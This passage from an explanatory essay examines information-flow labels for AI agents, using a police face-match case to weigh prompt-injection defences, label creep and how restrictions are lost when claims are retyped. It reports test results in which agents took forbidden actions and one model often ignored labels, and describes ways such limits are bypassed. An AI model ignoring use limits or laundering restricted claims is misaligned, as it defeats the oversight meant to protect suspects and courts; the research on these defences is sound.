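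CaMeL appears to reduce task completion more in a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026). None of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to the test and were comparing it with their own system, so the result may understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete. Kravchenko and colleagues report that *APPA*, which offers ways around a block, completed 64 to 91 percent of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. They used different tasks, so the results don't establish that *APPA* is better.

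All these experiments tested defences against planted instructions. They don't show how many legitimate warrant applications Cole's system would delay, and delaying a warrant could matter more than leaving an office message unsent.

### When inherited limits pile up

A derived item can only lose permissions, so a system that runs for long enough may restrict nearly everything. Security researchers call this label creep. Suppose that nine in ten items in a case file can be used as grounds for a warrant. If the restrictions are independent, the probability that a summary of 20 items can be used that way is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

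In an example from Microsoft, an agent reads two of Alex's emails, one from Priya with unpublished sales figures and one from Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures. Anything the agent writes next is for Alex only, because only Alex may read both emails. This rule stops the figures from reaching Marco, but it also means the agent would need approval to tell him that Alex is free for lunch.

Zhan and colleagues tested an extreme version by giving every saved memory the most restrictive label that any source in the conversation would justify. Agents took the action in only 5.1 percent of the cases where it was forbidden and the same share of the cases where it was allowed. When each memory had an accurate label, agents took the forbidden action about as rarely but the permitted one more than half the time. Accurate labels thus provided nearly all the safety without the extra restriction,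 as long as each label applied to a single claim.

Organising the agents differently helps a little. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that shared out tasks of 20 steps, with no way to remove a label. When one central agent relayed every message, it picked up restrictions and spread them. With five agents and four sensitive steps, the share of steps under restriction was about five percentage points higher than when the agents were linked directly. Giving the sensitive steps to particular agents reduced the spread, and so did using more agents. However, 20 agents that can all contact each other have 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 for five agents. No arrangement eliminated the spread. The simulation counted restricted steps rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't show how much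 work would have stopped.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim in a summary. With separate summaries, Cole's case file would have one for the face search and everything based on it, and another for the rest. The second could still support a warrant application.

A more ambitious approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep in tests with a small open model, but it missed a real influence in 3.9 percent of runs. Each miss removes a label without anyone noticing, which the inheritance rule was meant to prevent.

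*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests graded labels that measure how much information an output carries from a restricted source. FIDES has a related option that lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into one word. Neither idea suits a face match, because the one-word answer to "Is the man in the footage Cole?" is itself the claim that police aren't supposed to rely on.

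*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that inherited labels can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for lifting them. A system could instead send every blocked action to a person, but Microsoft says that frequent approval requests make people less vigilant. A supervisor who lifts thirty needless restrictions in a morning may not look closely at Cole's restriction.

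### Wrong labels and weak corroboration

Software enforces a label even when the label is wrong. If the center's software marks a fingerprint identification as a lead, it delays a sound application. If it marks Cole's match as a confirmed identification, the application goes through, and the log shows that the application passed the check. The judge may then trust the application more than if there had been no system.

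Programs can label some things accurately. In Zhan and colleagues' final test, labels assigned with a model's help matched the reference labels for 98.7 percent of 4,453 memories. The labels gave about 27 memories too much authority and about 31 too little. But the model only had to trace each claim to a message, whereas deciding whether a match may support a lineup takes legal judgement. Mistakes also block legitimate work. When Wang and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into 30 percent of the entries in their lists of permitted audiences, the share of tasks completed fell from 100 percent to 91 percent for one model and 87 percent for the other.

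The label is fixed in advance, but the supervisor must decide in each case what counts as corroboration. The inheritance rule gives her some help. A lineup that includes Cole because of the search is a derived item, so the witness's choice inherits the match's restrictions and can't lift them. The same applies to a detective's own comparison of the photographs. The rule would have blocked the weak second step in Robert Williams's case in Detroit, even if the police didn't understand why it was weak.

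But the police tested Cole's fingerprint only because the match gave them his name. If everything the match led to inherited its limit, no later evidence could lift it. So the system has to distinguish evidence that only repeats the resemblance from independent evidence that the police found because of it. One way is to ask whether the new evidence would probably point to Cole even if he were an innocent lookalike. A witness might well pick an innocent lookalike out of a lineup, but his fingerprint is unlikely to be inside the till. Phone records showing Cole near the shop are harder to classify, especially if he lives on the same street.

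A program can't settle such cases just by following links between records. It can require the supervisor to answer the question in writing, which gives a court or an auditor a written answer to examine. *APPA* also allows a second language model to act as the authority, which would avoid the fatigue people feel when they handle many approval requests. But the model could make the same mistake in every similar case, and a department that wanted quick approvals would have little reason to look for that mistake.

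### When somebody retypes the claim

The colleague can also read Cole's name on the screen and say "It's Cole" over the telephone. A use limit stored in the record doesn't carry over to the call. Encryption doesn't prevent this because, as Pearson and Casassa Mont acknowledge, the link between data and policy is broken once an authorised person decrypts the data.

The system can still act when the name comes back. *APPA* lets data without a label circulate, but treats the missing information as unknown. If an action depends on that information and no approved procedure can supply it, the code blocks the action. A warrant program could likewise reject a name until the officer chose from a list of ways police first got it. The list would include options such as a witness, a fingerprint or a face search, but not "developed as the suspect". An officer could choose a false answer, but it would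 be easier to prove a specific entry false than a vague phrase.

A language model that writes for people can put the use limit in the same sentence as the claim, in case the field is lost. Zhan and colleagues tested a similar approach, naming the source in the memory's own text. This helped only modestly on its own, but when the memory also had an accurate label, it cut the rate of forbidden actions from 5.8 to 2.7 percent. Nearly all of that reduction came from GPT-5.4 mini, the model that most often ignored labels, whose rate fell from 33 to 13 percent. Such wording therefore seems most useful as a backup for readers who overlook the field.

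The agents in that test read the sentence as the researchers had written it, so the result doesn't show whether the limit would survive a retelling. A limit at the end of a sentence is easy to cut, so "Cole matched the footage (lead only)" becomes "Cole matched the footage" when someone shortens it. "The software ranked Cole first among 200 lookalikes" is harder to shorten into an identification, because what remains is still about a ranking. No experiment seems to have compared the two wordings over several handoffs. The voice-message method that Graeber and colleagues used for economic forecasts would suit such an experiment. Half the speakers would pass on each version, and new listeners would say how sure they were that Cole was the man in the footage.
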